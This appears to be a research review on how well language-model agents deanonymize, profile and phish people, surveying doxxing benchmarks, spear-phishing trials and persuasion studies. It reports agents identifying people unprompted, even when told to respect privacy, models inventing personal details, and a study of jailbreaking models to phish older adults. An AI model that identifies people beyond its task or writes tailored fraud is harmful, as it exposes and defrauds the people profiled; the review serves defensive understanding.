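As an invented example, suppose the system correctly matches 50% of the people who have a match (t), wrongly matches 2% of them (w), and gives a false match for 1% of the people who have none (f). If everyone has a match, 96% of the system's answers are right. If only one person in 100 has one, 33% are right, because the system makes about one false match among the other 99 people and finds the true match only half the time. The attacker can compensate by acting only on the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculated that 90% precision was possible even when one person in 10,000 had a match, but the system would then find only about 9% of the matches.

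Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, which anyone can download. They had a language model write 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on facts about a real person who had taken questions from the public on Reddit and linked to a web page. They then removed names and other direct identifiers and asked agents to identify the person behind each interview. The five best set-ups named the right person 47% to 48% of the time.

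The agents had more difficulty finding the right person than recognising them. Once that person appeared in the search results, the agents named them in more than 88% of cases. They also gave many wrong names. For six of the set-ups, 18% to 45% of all the names were right, but 89% to 97% of the names the model marked as high confidence were right. An attacker who kept only the high-confidence names would have little checking to do.

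An agent may also identify someone without being asked to. Wen and Li report that Ko and colleagues, in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), found that agents can work out identities during harmless-looking analysis. When Wen and Li instructed their own agents to respect privacy, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6% on the interviews used for that comparison. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent's searches had already found it.

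### How profiles go wrong

About one in ten of the Hacker News agent's answers described the wrong person. The tests seldom start from details as vague as a common name and a town, so they show little about how often agents confuse people who share a name. Heiding and colleagues' agent, for example, started with each volunteer's affiliation and field of work, and it produced comprehensive profiles of 88% of the volunteers.

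Old information causes a different problem, which most scoring methods don't detect. Kim and colleagues' annotators accepted a phone number if it matched one on the web, so they would have counted a number that the professor gave up years ago as correct. Outdated facts can still identify people. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into two sets a year apart, and their system matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. But a fraudulent message about a job that the recipient left last year reveals the fraud.

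Agents and models also make things up. Without web access, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 1,384 supposed computer science professors, and only 795 of the names were correct. Searching the web removes much of this error, but models can still invent details when they turn a profile into a message. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, had models write emails based on the posts of 200 Instagram users, but did not send them. The users' posts contained eight or nine distinct names of people, organisations, places and so on, while the emails contained between 17 and 50, most of them fabricated. Typically only one or two details came from the user. An invented friend of the recipient would probably harm the attack, though an invented employer for the sender would not.

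A model's confidence doesn't always show whether it has found the right name. When Wen and Li let DeepSeek-V4 Flash search the web, 99% of the names it marked as very high confidence were right. Without search, only 55% were right, and the model marked a larger share of its answers as confident.

People who have left almost no trace online are the hardest to profile, and a model may guess instead of reporting that it found nothing. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) found in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* that models made guesses about the owners of suspended accounts from only a name and a profile picture. Two of the models failed to infer the social and economic status of users who had no picture or followed nobody, although the sample was too small to establish a pattern. A guess based on a name or face describes what people with that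 name or face tend to be like. A message built on it would be little better than a generic one, even though the attacker had paid for the research.

### Who the test subjects were

The tests use people about whom researchers could find or verify something, but most people in the long tail are not professors, programmers or public figures.

| Test | People profiled | Why researchers could use them |
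|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Computer science professors and students | Universities and laboratories list them |
| Staab and colleagues | Reddit users in forums likely to contain personal details | Readers could infer facts from their comments |
| Du and colleagues | Heavy Reddit users, public figures, academics | They had long posting histories or public biographies |
| Lermen and colleagues | Hacker News users with LinkedIn links | They had published the correct answer |
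| Wen and Li | People who took questions on Reddit | They had linked to a page about themselves |
| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | 200 randomly chosen public Instagram accounts | The accounts were open to anyone |

Some of this selection is unavoidable, because researchers need to know the truth to score an answer, and it is easiest to learn about people who have published it. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall is probably too high for this reason. Selection also seems to have affected Wen and Li's results. Three of their models identified between 15% and 28% of the interviews from training alone, without searching the web, which would be very unlikely for people who had barely appeared online.

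The best evidence of how much the choice of subjects matters comes from 1,250 real interviews about AI at work, which Anthropic published after removing identifying details. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the interviews with scientists, choosing those who discussed their past research, and judged that their agent identified nine. Wen and Li tried all 1,250, including those with people in creative and other jobs, and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. On the synthetic interviews, their best set-ups were right about 47% of the time, roughly 14 times as often. The true figure for the real interviews could be higher than 3.4%, since nobody knows who most of the participants are, but it is unlikely to be close to 47%.

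If attempts cost $1 to $4 each, as they did for Lermen and colleagues, and 3.4% succeed, identifying one person costs roughly $30 to $120. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different systems. Still, a price in that range would make most people unprofitable to attack this way.

Unmasking anonymous people is the hardest task, but a fraudster who already has someone's email address does not need to do it. Kim and colleagues gave models the email addresses of 60 volunteers, then surveyed each volunteer about the emails the models wrote. Only about 27 of the volunteers worked outside universities. Up to 40.7% of them said that nothing in an email matched them, even when the agent had searched the web, compared with at most 12.1% of the academic researchers. Most of the non-academic group still received an email that contained something true about them. However, they all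 had professional addresses and were all recruited through industry contacts, so people without an employer's website might well be harder to profile.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues came closest to sampling ordinary people, because they drew their 200 accounts at random from 10,000 public ones. They concluded that 10 to 15 posts give an attacker most of the useful context, and half of the accounts had at least 20 posts. But they measured how much information the posts contained without checking whether it was true of the account's owner. They also could not include people with private accounts or no account.

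On this evidence, cheap profiling already works for ordinary people who post regularly in public or whose employers describe them online. The tests give no good reason to think that an agent searching the open web would find enough to write about for anyone else. Criminals can also buy personal files from data brokers or use stolen records. The tests did not include these sources, which may cover many of the people who have little about them on the open web.

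### Money and susceptibility

An attacker choosing among a million people wants to know who has money available and who would hand it over. Income is the closest attribute to available money that researchers have tested, and models infer it less accurately than most other attributes. Staab and colleagues could label the income of only 40 of their 520 Reddit users with reasonable certainty, so GPT-4's score of 62.5% means 25 correct answers. Some of its errors were small, such as guessing a low income for someone who had none.

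*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether models and people could infer details such as age and income from the advertisements someone had seen online. The best model estimated age more accurately than people did, missing by an average of 1.15 age brackets compared with their 1.58, but both struggled with income. The difficulty may lie in the data, and better models will not help much if it contains few clues.

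Income is also a poor measure of what a fraudster can take. A retired person may have a small income and large savings, while a bookkeeper who can approve a firm's payments may earn an ordinary salary. The bookkeeper is much easier to find, because job titles are often public and models infer occupation well. Profiling from public sources should therefore help fraudsters more against organisations, where a person's role determines what they can hand over, than against private savings.

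Susceptibility to manipulation is even harder to assess, and a detailed profile may not reveal it. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could estimate personality traits from people's posts, more accurately for women and younger users. But knowing that someone is agreeable or conscientious does not show that they would pay a false invoice. That would require evidence linking the trait to actual losses, and the link might differ between kinds of fraud.

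Casoria and Romano went further than the others by having their system predict, from each volunteer's profile, how that person would rank several personalised approaches. The predictions matched the volunteers' real choices significantly better than chance. This is useful for choosing a pretext, because it suggests which story a given person would find most appealing. It doesn't help an attacker decide whom to contact, which requires comparing people with each other. The test compares approaches for one person at a time, and even somebody who would never fall for any of them can still rank them.

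Herley's analysis of target selection depends on how much more common a given sign is among viable targets than among everyone else, but none of these tests measures that ratio. To estimate it, researchers would have to profile a large group and then record who fell for a fraud and how much they lost, but they cannot ethically defraud people themselves.

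## Experiments that sent profiled phishing to real recipients

Several research teams have sent people harmless test emails that a language model wrote from a profile of each recipient, then counted who clicked the link. Some also sent a generic email to other people for comparison.

The two most complete trials appear to contradict each other. In one, more than half of the people who received automated emails clicked, the same share as for emails written by human experts. In the other, about a tenth clicked, and a human writer got more than twice as many clicks per email as the software.

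### Volunteers who expected targeted email

For their 2024 trial, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and flyers on and near campuses, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. They told the volunteers to expect marketing emails targeted using the affiliation and field of work they gave when signing up, but did not mention phishing or say they would record clicks.

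They then divided the volunteers at random into four groups of about 25:

- The control group received an email adapted from real spam, which advertised a research workshop that charged a fee.
- The expert group received an email that the researchers had written themselves, following published advice on persuasion. It appeared to come from an eminent academic and offered a few places on a research project, with a deadline for applying.
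- The automated group received emails that the researchers' agent had produced alone, from the web search to the final text.
- For the last group, two of the researchers checked the agent's profiles and emails and corrected them where they saw a need.

In the control group, 12% of people clicked. The rate was 54% for both the expert email and the automated emails, and 56% for the automated emails with human help. That help unsurprisingly made little difference, since humans corrected 8% of the profiles and edited 48% of the texts, usually by changing a word or two.

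The groups were so small that one person's click changes the rate by about four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the automated emails (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 36% to 71%. The trial therefore shows clearly that the automated emails got more clicks than the spam, but it could easily have missed a 20-point difference between the software and the experts, in either direction.

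Of the agent's profiles, 88% were accurate and sufficient, 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% (one or two people in a sample this size) described somebody else. Afterwards, about 40% of those who answered questions in the two AI groups gave personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. One respondent said the content was "specific to me and included relevant information about my research".

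The agent tied with human experts who wrote one email about a cross-disciplinary project and sent it to their whole group. That email worked because everyone in the group was a student or researcher. On Heiding and colleagues' scale, the agent's emails had the highest level of personalisation and the experts' email had the middle level. The trial therefore does not show that the agent could match an expert who had studied each recipient.

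One good email aimed at a type of person did as well as about two dozen emails based on individual profiles, which raises doubt about how much the agent's research helped. Heiding and colleagues reasonably expect the single email to do badly with a larger and more varied audience, but a criminal could write one email for each occupation without profiling anybody.

A formatting mistake makes the experts' 54% click rate even less reliable. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link covered a large block of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. The difference could be due to chance, but counting only the correctly formatted emails would lower the rate to 38%.

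### Employees who had been warned

Czybik and colleagues presented a much larger trial at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. It covered 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, including researchers, administrators, technicians and student workers. The university made it part of its compulsory security training, so nobody could opt out. This avoided relying on volunteers, who may be unusually willing to read the emails they agreed to receive.

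The researchers started from email addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of them, or 51.8%. The other 3,731 employees could receive only generic emails. For the 4,010, an automated process read the first five search results, extracted what seemed to be about the person and wrote a profile. It then picked a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote an email. Most of these emails were about academic matters, such as a conference invitation or a request to collaborate.

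The trial sent automated emails to 3,310 people. A senior security researcher wrote by hand to another 100, chosen at random. The researcher read about each recipient for five minutes and then had two minutes to write the email. This comparison is much fairer than the one in the volunteer trial, because the researcher used the same kind of public pages and the same invented senders as the software, and wrote a different message for each person.

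One of the two generic emails asked people to reset their password for the university's file-sharing service, and closely followed a message from earlier training exercises. The other, written by a language model, invited them to take a survey about communication within the university.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing, automated | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
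| Spear phishing, written by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a language model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the automated emails because they divide those 330 clicks by the number of emails sent. The table uses the number delivered, as Czybik and colleagues do for the other three types.

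### Why the results differ

Much of the gap between 54% and 10% comes from what the recipients were led to expect. The volunteers had agreed to receive emails based on their affiliation and field, so a message about their research looked like what they had signed up for. In Braunschweig, staff received a warning and training material a week before the first test email, with instructions to delete anything suspicious and not to click on links even if they thought the email was part of the exercise. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who received no warning clicked more often.

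Click rates also vary widely between organisations. In a 2025 trial by Weinz and colleagues, which Czybik and colleagues summarise, emails written by a language model got click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, without any individual personalisation. The difference in click rates between two kinds of email sent to similar people in the same trial is therefore more informative than any single rate, and neither 54% nor 10% should be treated as the success rate of AI phishing.

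The software also differed in quality. Czybik and colleagues ran small models on their own computers, partly to protect the employees' data and partly to model a criminal who wanted to leave no trace with an AI company. When they tried ChatGPT on a few people who had consented, it produced better profiles. Heiding and colleagues used some of the strongest models of 2024. Their agent was given each volunteer's affiliation and field at the start and, unlike the Braunschweig system, was not limited to the first five search results.

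Newer models would probably do better than the models used in Braunschweig. The handwritten emails suggest how much better, since they show what a skilled person could do with seven minutes and a handful of public pages. Only 99 were delivered, but even the lower end of the confidence interval, about 17%, is well above the automated rate. Neither trial used a model that would be current at the end of 2026, so neither shows whether agents have since matched the handwritten emails.

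The university exempted the test emails from its spam filter, but this probably didn't inflate the click rate by much. When the researchers separately tested 3,949 of their emails against the university's commercial filters, the filters flagged one. Heiding and colleagues had no exemption from their volunteers' email filters, and report that these blocked none of the AI-written emails.

### How much the personalisation added

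Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation made people 2.74 times as likely to click. They calculate this by dividing the click rate for all spear phishing, including the handwritten emails, by the rate for all generic phishing. The comparison is uneven because everyone who received spear phishing had some public information online, while most recipients of generic phishing had none.

Employees with public information clicked on generic emails more often than employees without it. Among those without, 112 of 3,106 clicked, or 3.6%. The researchers had also set aside 600 employees with public information to receive generic emails. Of the 547 whose emails arrived, 32 clicked, or 5.9%. Some of the employees without public information may seldom use their work email, which would explain their lower click rate. A larger share of the emails sent to them also could not be delivered.

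These 600 employees make a fair comparison possible, because the researchers chose them at random from the same population that received the automated spear phishing. The benefit of automated personalisation is then

(330/3,177) ÷ (32/547) = 10.4% ÷ 5.9% ≈ 1.8

The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 1.25 to 2.5, so the personalisation very probably helped, but by less than the headline figure. The ratio also depends on which generic email is used for comparison, since the automated emails got 2.1 times as many clicks as the password-reset notice but 1.5 times as many as the survey invitation. The handwritten emails got about four times as many clicks as the two generic ones together, so the public pages contained useful material that the software did not exploit.

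BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, gives a third figure for the increase, 2.4 times. That is roughly the published automated rate divided by the rate for the password-reset notice, and the comparison is again not restricted to people with public information. BIFOLD adds that the true effect is probably larger, since the models were simple and the staff had been trained and warned.

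The point about the models is sound. Training and warnings almost certainly lowered the number of clicks, but they may have exaggerated the ratio of clicks on the tailored email to clicks on the generic one. Staff had seen password-reset emails in previous exercises and had presumably learned to distrust them, but an invitation that mentioned their own work was new. In an organisation without such training, the generic email might have done much better and the tailored one only a little better.

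Personalisation produced about 4.5 extra clicks per 100 emails delivered, so each extra click has to be worth at least the cost of about 22 personalised emails. That is about 66 cents at the three cents per email that Czybik and colleagues report. The volunteer trial implies a far larger gain, 42 clicks per 100 emails, but its control email was adapted from ordinary spam, while both generic emails in Braunschweig were adapted to the university. Much of the larger gain probably came from sending a relevant, well-written message instead of a poor one, because the experts' email achieved the same gain without research on individual recipients.

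### People with longer profiles clicked less

In the Braunschweig experiment, Czybik and colleagues sorted the profiles by length into three groups of about equal size. The people with the longest profiles clicked half as often as the rest, although the researchers had expected them to be the easiest to deceive. Dividing the 547 generic emails in the same way shows how much the personalisation added in each group.

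| Length of profile | Automated spear phishing | Generic phishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) | 1.2 |

People with long profiles were about as likely as the others to click on a generic email, so they do not seem to have been more careful in general. Personalisation had very little effect on them. The ratios are rough because each is based on 10 or 12 generic clicks, but the fall from about 12% to 6% in the spear-phishing column is far too large to be due to chance.

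Czybik and colleagues think the software made poor use of abundant material. When it knew only a few facts about a person, it repeated them, and the resulting email was short and concrete. When it knew a lot, it paraphrased and generalised until little of the person was left. They support this with three measurements:

1. The profiles in the long group shared fewer words with the web pages behind them. The similarity score (at the 60th percentile) was 0.2, compared with 0.28 for medium profiles and 0.4 for short ones.

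2. The typical email in the long group reused 17% of the words in the profile, compared with 18% in the other two groups.

3. In the long group, 70% of emails had almost none of their most frequent words in common with the profile. The figures for the medium and short groups were 62% and 65%.

The first measurement fits the explanation well, but the other two are weak evidence for it. A fall from 18% to 17% can hardly explain losing half of the clicks. And 17% of a long profile is probably more words than 18% of a short one, so emails to people with long profiles may have contained more personal material than the others. The measurements are also only word counts, so they don't show whether the details were correct or whether the recipient would care about them.

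Inaccurate profiles may be part of the problem. The researchers sorted people by the length of the profile the model wrote, which only roughly measures how much about them is public. They noticed that some profiles blended people with similar names, which can make a profile longer.

The recipients' jobs could also matter. University employees with a lot of information online are often established academics, who receive many unsolicited conference invitations and may delete them without much thought. The generic emails can't rule this out, because they were about a password and a staff survey. Sending handwritten invitations to several hundred people with long profiles would help separate the explanations. If those emails did well, the software would be at fault. Only 100 people in Braunschweig received handwritten emails, too few to compare reliably by profile length.

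*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 180 working adults in the United States, suggests that correct details do not make people less willing to open phishing links. Participants gave their job title, their responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a description of a project they shared. A language model used this to write each of them eight phishing emails with increasing amounts of detail. Participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, and none went to their inboxes. They said they would open the link in 31.9% of the emails that mentioned only their workplace and 43.0% of those that also had their name, job, coworker and project.

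Adding a description of the person's responsibilities to their name and job title made no difference to the stated click rate. The clearest gain came from adding the coworker and the project. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. One participant objected to an email about lesson plans because the job did not involve any. Participants supplied the facts themselves, so the software could not confuse them with anyone else. This was the main advantage these emails had over those in Braunschweig.

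People's predictions of their own behaviour are a poor guide to how often they click. By respondents' own account, nearly a third of the least personalised emails in the survey would have succeeded, although everyone knew they were fake, while generic emails in Braunschweig fooled about 4% of recipients. The survey is still useful for comparing levels of detail. Together with the Braunschweig result, it suggests that a large public footprint gives no lasting protection, because the drop in clicks probably came from errors and vague writing that better models would reduce.

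Automated research gained the attacker about seven extra clicks per 100 emails among people with short profiles and about one among people with long ones. A department web page and a few other mentions seem to have been enough for the research to help. This fits the idea that automation extends tailored attacks to people who are not prominent. However, everyone in the trial had a university work address, and nearly half of the staff had too little online for the system to attempt a profile.

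### A student trial and the cost of mistaken identity

In a small experiment in Milan for the master's thesis *Artificial Scams*, Maroni (2026) tested a system that began with only an email address. It tried to work out the owner's name, looked for their social media pages and wrote an email about something that seemed to interest them. The system used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models from 2025. Of the 28 students who received one of these emails, 8 clicked (29%), compared with 1 of 28 other students who received a generic phishing email (4%).

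A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, even with so few people, but the two groups were not alike. The first group were volunteers, mostly computer science and engineering students, who had filled in a form from their lecturers. They had agreed to let the researchers process their personal data, and many had supplied links to their social media pages, though Maroni did not give these to the system. The university's IT department chose the second group from engineering students in its regular phishing-awareness programme. As in the trial by Heiding and colleagues, some of the extra clicks may have come from people who expected to hear from a study.

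In the first group, the system chose a relevant topic for 14 of the students, and 7 of them clicked. The other 14 received an email on an irrelevant or generic topic, and only one clicked, the same number as among the 28 who got ordinary phishing. Personalisation therefore hardly helped when the topic didn't suit the recipient. None of the five students whose emails used the wrong name clicked, compared with 8 of the 23 whose name was right, but with only five wrong names, that could easily be luck.

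Maroni did not assign topics at random, so the students whose interests the system found may also have been more active online and more willing to respond. Still, the result fits what participants told Francia and colleagues about mistaken details.

Tests of the separate steps show that the model was good at choosing a topic from a page, and that much of its failure came from reading about the wrong person. Maroni assembled a set of 200 people whose personal websites listed their real social media accounts. The system found the correct LinkedIn page in 57% of cases and the correct Instagram page in 35%. In another 26%, it picked somebody else's Instagram page. The topics were relevant 85.5% of the time when judged against the pages the system had found, but only 50.5% of the time when judged against the person's real pages.

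The type of address made a large difference to the first step. The correct name was among the system's guesses 91% of the time for Enron addresses, which followed a consistent pattern, but only 47% of the time for a mixture of outside addresses from the same collection of emails and 56% for addresses on personal websites. An attacker who starts with a list of personal addresses would therefore make many more mistakes than one who targets a company's staff. This makes it harder to defraud private individuals, who are most of the long tail.

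### Tailoring to the organisation

The trials discussed so far did not measure what recipients did after clicking. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a student thesis at Utrecht University, measured both clicks and how many recipients went on to complete an action. It used a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm, and Utrecht University's *Welcome to our study on Generative AI effectiveness in email* names KPMG as the partner. A language model personalised some emails to the organisation and others to the individual employee, using demographic and occupational data.

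Tailored emails led to significantly more clicks and completed actions than generic emails. Emails tailored to the organisation led to more completed actions than emails tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests that very personal emails may make some people suspicious. Results did not differ significantly between GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

The generic emails came from earlier campaigns, so other changes at the firm could explain some of the improvement over them. The two kinds of personalisation were tested in the same experiment, so comparing them avoids this problem. The result of that comparison is consistent with the success of the experts' single email in the volunteer trial. If knowing where someone works accounts for most of the gain, attackers have less reason to research each person, however cheap the research becomes. Ordinary employees could still receive the message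 because of their employer, and hiding their own details would not help them much.

### Older adults without profiles

Most of the people in these trials were students or employees. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested older people, whom fraudsters are known to target. They recruited 108 volunteers through a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and told them the study was about email behaviour. Each person received one to three phishing emails written by a language model. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link. Measured per email, the rate was 12 out of 268 (4.5%).

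The second figure is the one to compare with the other trials, in which each person received a single test email. It is close to the rate for generic phishing in Braunschweig, and these emails were also generic. They came from a small number of templates, with offers such as a free coffee at a charity event, and the researchers did not profile anyone. No group received tailored emails or ordinary spam, so the trial cannot show whether profiling recipients would have increased the number of victims or whether a human would have written better emails.

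The experiment does show that untailored emails from a chatbot can already get clicks from retired people, even volunteers who knew that a study was under way. Heiding and Lermen think that knowing this, and receiving several emails within a few days, may have made people more cautious than usual. According to a Reuters report on the same experiment (Carrier Management, 2025), only five of the nine emails tested drew any clicks. A criminal could try many versions on a small group and then send the best one to everybody, which would raise the click rate without any information about individuals.

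To justify reconnaissance, a tailored email has to beat the best generic one an attacker can find, and language models have made good generic emails easier to find. None of these trials compared tailored emails with a generic email that had outperformed other generic emails in testing. Czybik and colleagues came closest by choosing the most promising of three model-written drafts, and personalisation showed its smallest advantage against that email.

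### What a click shows

A click shows that the email arrived, that the person opened it, and that it interested them enough to follow a link. In the trials by Heiding and colleagues, by Czybik and colleagues and in Milan, the link led to a page that explained the study. Nobody was asked for a password or a payment, so nobody had the chance to become suspicious at that stage and leave. Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 people who clicked as "compromised", but those people hadn't lost or revealed anything.

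Some people click because they are suspicious or curious. In Braunschweig, 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed a questionnaire afterwards. Those who had received automated spear phishing tended to agree that they had suspected something was wrong, and they reported curiosity as their strongest motive. This is weak evidence because so few people answered, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who clicked would have typed in a password.

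Personalisation might raise or lower the share of people who enter a password after clicking. Someone who trusts an email because it describes their project may be readier to log in on the linked page. But the email may also attract people who only want to know more about a conference and will leave when the page asks for a password. The Utrecht result shows that more personal detail doesn't always get more people to complete an action. The 1.8-fold increase in clicks in Braunschweig therefore doesn't imply a 1.8-fold increase in stolen money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many phishing clicks lead to a gain for the attacker, and borrowed figures from legitimate marketing for their economic model.

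Even a person who is completely deceived may not lose money. A retired physician aged 85, who clicked in the trial with older adults, told the researchers that a real phishing scam had recently almost succeeded, but the bank declined the transaction.

Counting clicks can also understate the danger. Three of the Milan students replied to the personalised email, including at least one who had not clicked, while nobody replied to the generic one. Some replies complained about mistakes in the personal details, but even a complaint is useful for a fraud that depends on conversation, because it shows that the owner of the address reads the messages.

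The value of a click also depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants to break into an organisation may need only one employee to make a mistake. Automated spear phishing produced 330 clicks from 3,177 recipients. At the rate for employees with public information, generic emails to the same people would have produced about 186, which is still far more than one. For that attacker, the main advantage of writing a different email to each person may be that security staff cannot find and delete the rest as soon as somebody reports one. A fraudster who takes money from individuals gains from each additional victim, so the extra 144 clicks would matter more.

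All these trials were also brief. Most recipients saw one tailored email, at a time when such emails were still unusual, so the trials cannot show how much their advantage over generic emails would shrink once people learned to distrust them. Measuring that would require sending both kinds of email to the same population repeatedly over months.

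## Whether personal information makes manipulation work better

The email trials compared whole methods of attack, so a poor result could come from a bad profile, a badly written message or a recipient who didn't care about the details. Other experiments isolate the effect of personal information by giving one persuader facts about a person, withholding them from another, and keeping everything else the same. In political persuasion, the facts have usually added little. They seem to help more in simulated phishing, where they make a false identity believable.

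### Political persuasion

The early results conflicted. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found, across four studies with 1,788 people in total, that messages ChatGPT matched to a psychological profile influenced people significantly more than unmatched ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a similar advantage for political advertisements matched to personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the advantage remained even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

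Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no benefit from personalizing messages. They had GPT-4 write short messages on four political issues, tailoring some with up to nine facts that participants had supplied about themselves. Generic messages moved opinion by an average of 6.2 percentage points and tailored ones by 4.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Giving the model more facts did not clearly help. One possible reason is that GPT-4 relied on crude stereotypes of demographic groups. After critics objected, they agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result did not rule out a benefit from AI personalization.

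The most quoted result comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 people for ten-minute text debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then measured the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

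Compared with a human opponent who had no personal information, GPT-4 with the information raised those odds by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). GPT-4 without it raised them by 21.9%, and humans who had the information did slightly worse than humans who lacked it, but neither of these differences was statistically significant.

The 81.2% increase combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal information. The effect of the information alone is an increase of about 49% (1.812 divided by 1.219). The paper originally described this as significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase (P = 0.07), so the experiment is compatible with both no benefit from the personal information and a large one.

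*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) repeats the misreading. It cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and as evidence of a consensus that personalization is decisive.

Larger experiments suggest that personalization has a small effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on teachers' political views with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to persuade some participants with a generic message, some with a message tailored to their survey answers, and some through a six-turn conversation. Each approach moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither the tailored message nor the conversation clearly did better than the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points, but could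 easily have missed a smaller one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to measure an effect that small. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and the more elaborate versions also used nine facts such as age and party. Personal information increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version increased it by more than one point. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so the information made the models about 5% more persuasive. Several other changes had much larger effects.

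| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 one | 3.50 |

This is the best evidence that personal information has a real but small effect on political persuasion. The figure for computing power is estimated from the trend across models, while the others come from direct comparisons between conditions.

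Tailoring a message to a wrong profile can weaken it more than tailoring it to an accurate one strengthens it. When Hackenburg and Margetts deliberately tailored messages to the wrong attributes, the messages moved opinion by 3.1 points, half as much as generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports a similar pattern for charity appeals. Correctly personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of its two studies, but appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worst in both.

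If an accurate profile adds 0.43 points and a wrong one subtracts 3.1, personalization stops being worthwhile once about 12% of profiles are wrong. This threshold is only a rough guide, because one figure comes from conversations and the other from single messages. It is close to the error rate of the agent that tried to identify Hacker News users, which named the wrong person in about 10% of its answers.

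### Why a fraud may gain more from personal details

In the political experiments, models used personal information to decide which argument to make. But a good argument for a tax may persuade most people for the same reasons, whatever their age or job. A fraudster can use the same information to support a lie about who is writing. If an email mentions a colleague and a project that outsiders would not know about, the recipient has reason to believe the sender belongs to the organisation. The experiments did not test this use, so their small effects may not carry over to fraud.

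*Personalized persuasion* (Xu, Singh and Rajivan, 2023) tested whether personal information makes manipulation work better, using a simulation called SpearSim. In each of 28 groups of four students, one student played the attacker. The other three handled the email of a fictional office worker and didn't know that one of the group was trying to deceive them. Each attacker made nine attempts by rewriting template emails, for a total of 252 attacks.

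In half of the groups, the attacker knew only the worker's name, gender, location, birth date and education, while in the other half the attacker also knew about the worker's family, bank, employer, position and co-workers. The odds of a successful attack were 2.97 times as high with the extra information. The standard error in Xu's dissertation, *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning* (2023), implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 7.2. The extra information therefore probably helped the attacker, but how much is very uncertain.

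The published abstract says that recipients were "2.97 times more vulnerable", which overstates the result because 2.97 is a ratio of odds. For example, if 40% of attacks succeeded without the extra information, an odds ratio of 2.97 would mean that 66% succeeded with it, or about 1.7 times as many.

Some of the benefit may have come from extra effort. Attackers with more information made an average of 167 more edits to each email, and the more heavily edited emails were more successful. This matters less for an attacker who uses software, since the extra rewriting would take almost no effort.

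Among the attackers who had the fuller profiles, emails that drew on several kinds of information did not do significantly better than those that used only the basic facts, although some of the groups compared were very small. Including the recipient's name made no significant difference, but emails that mentioned the employer received 15.9% more responses.

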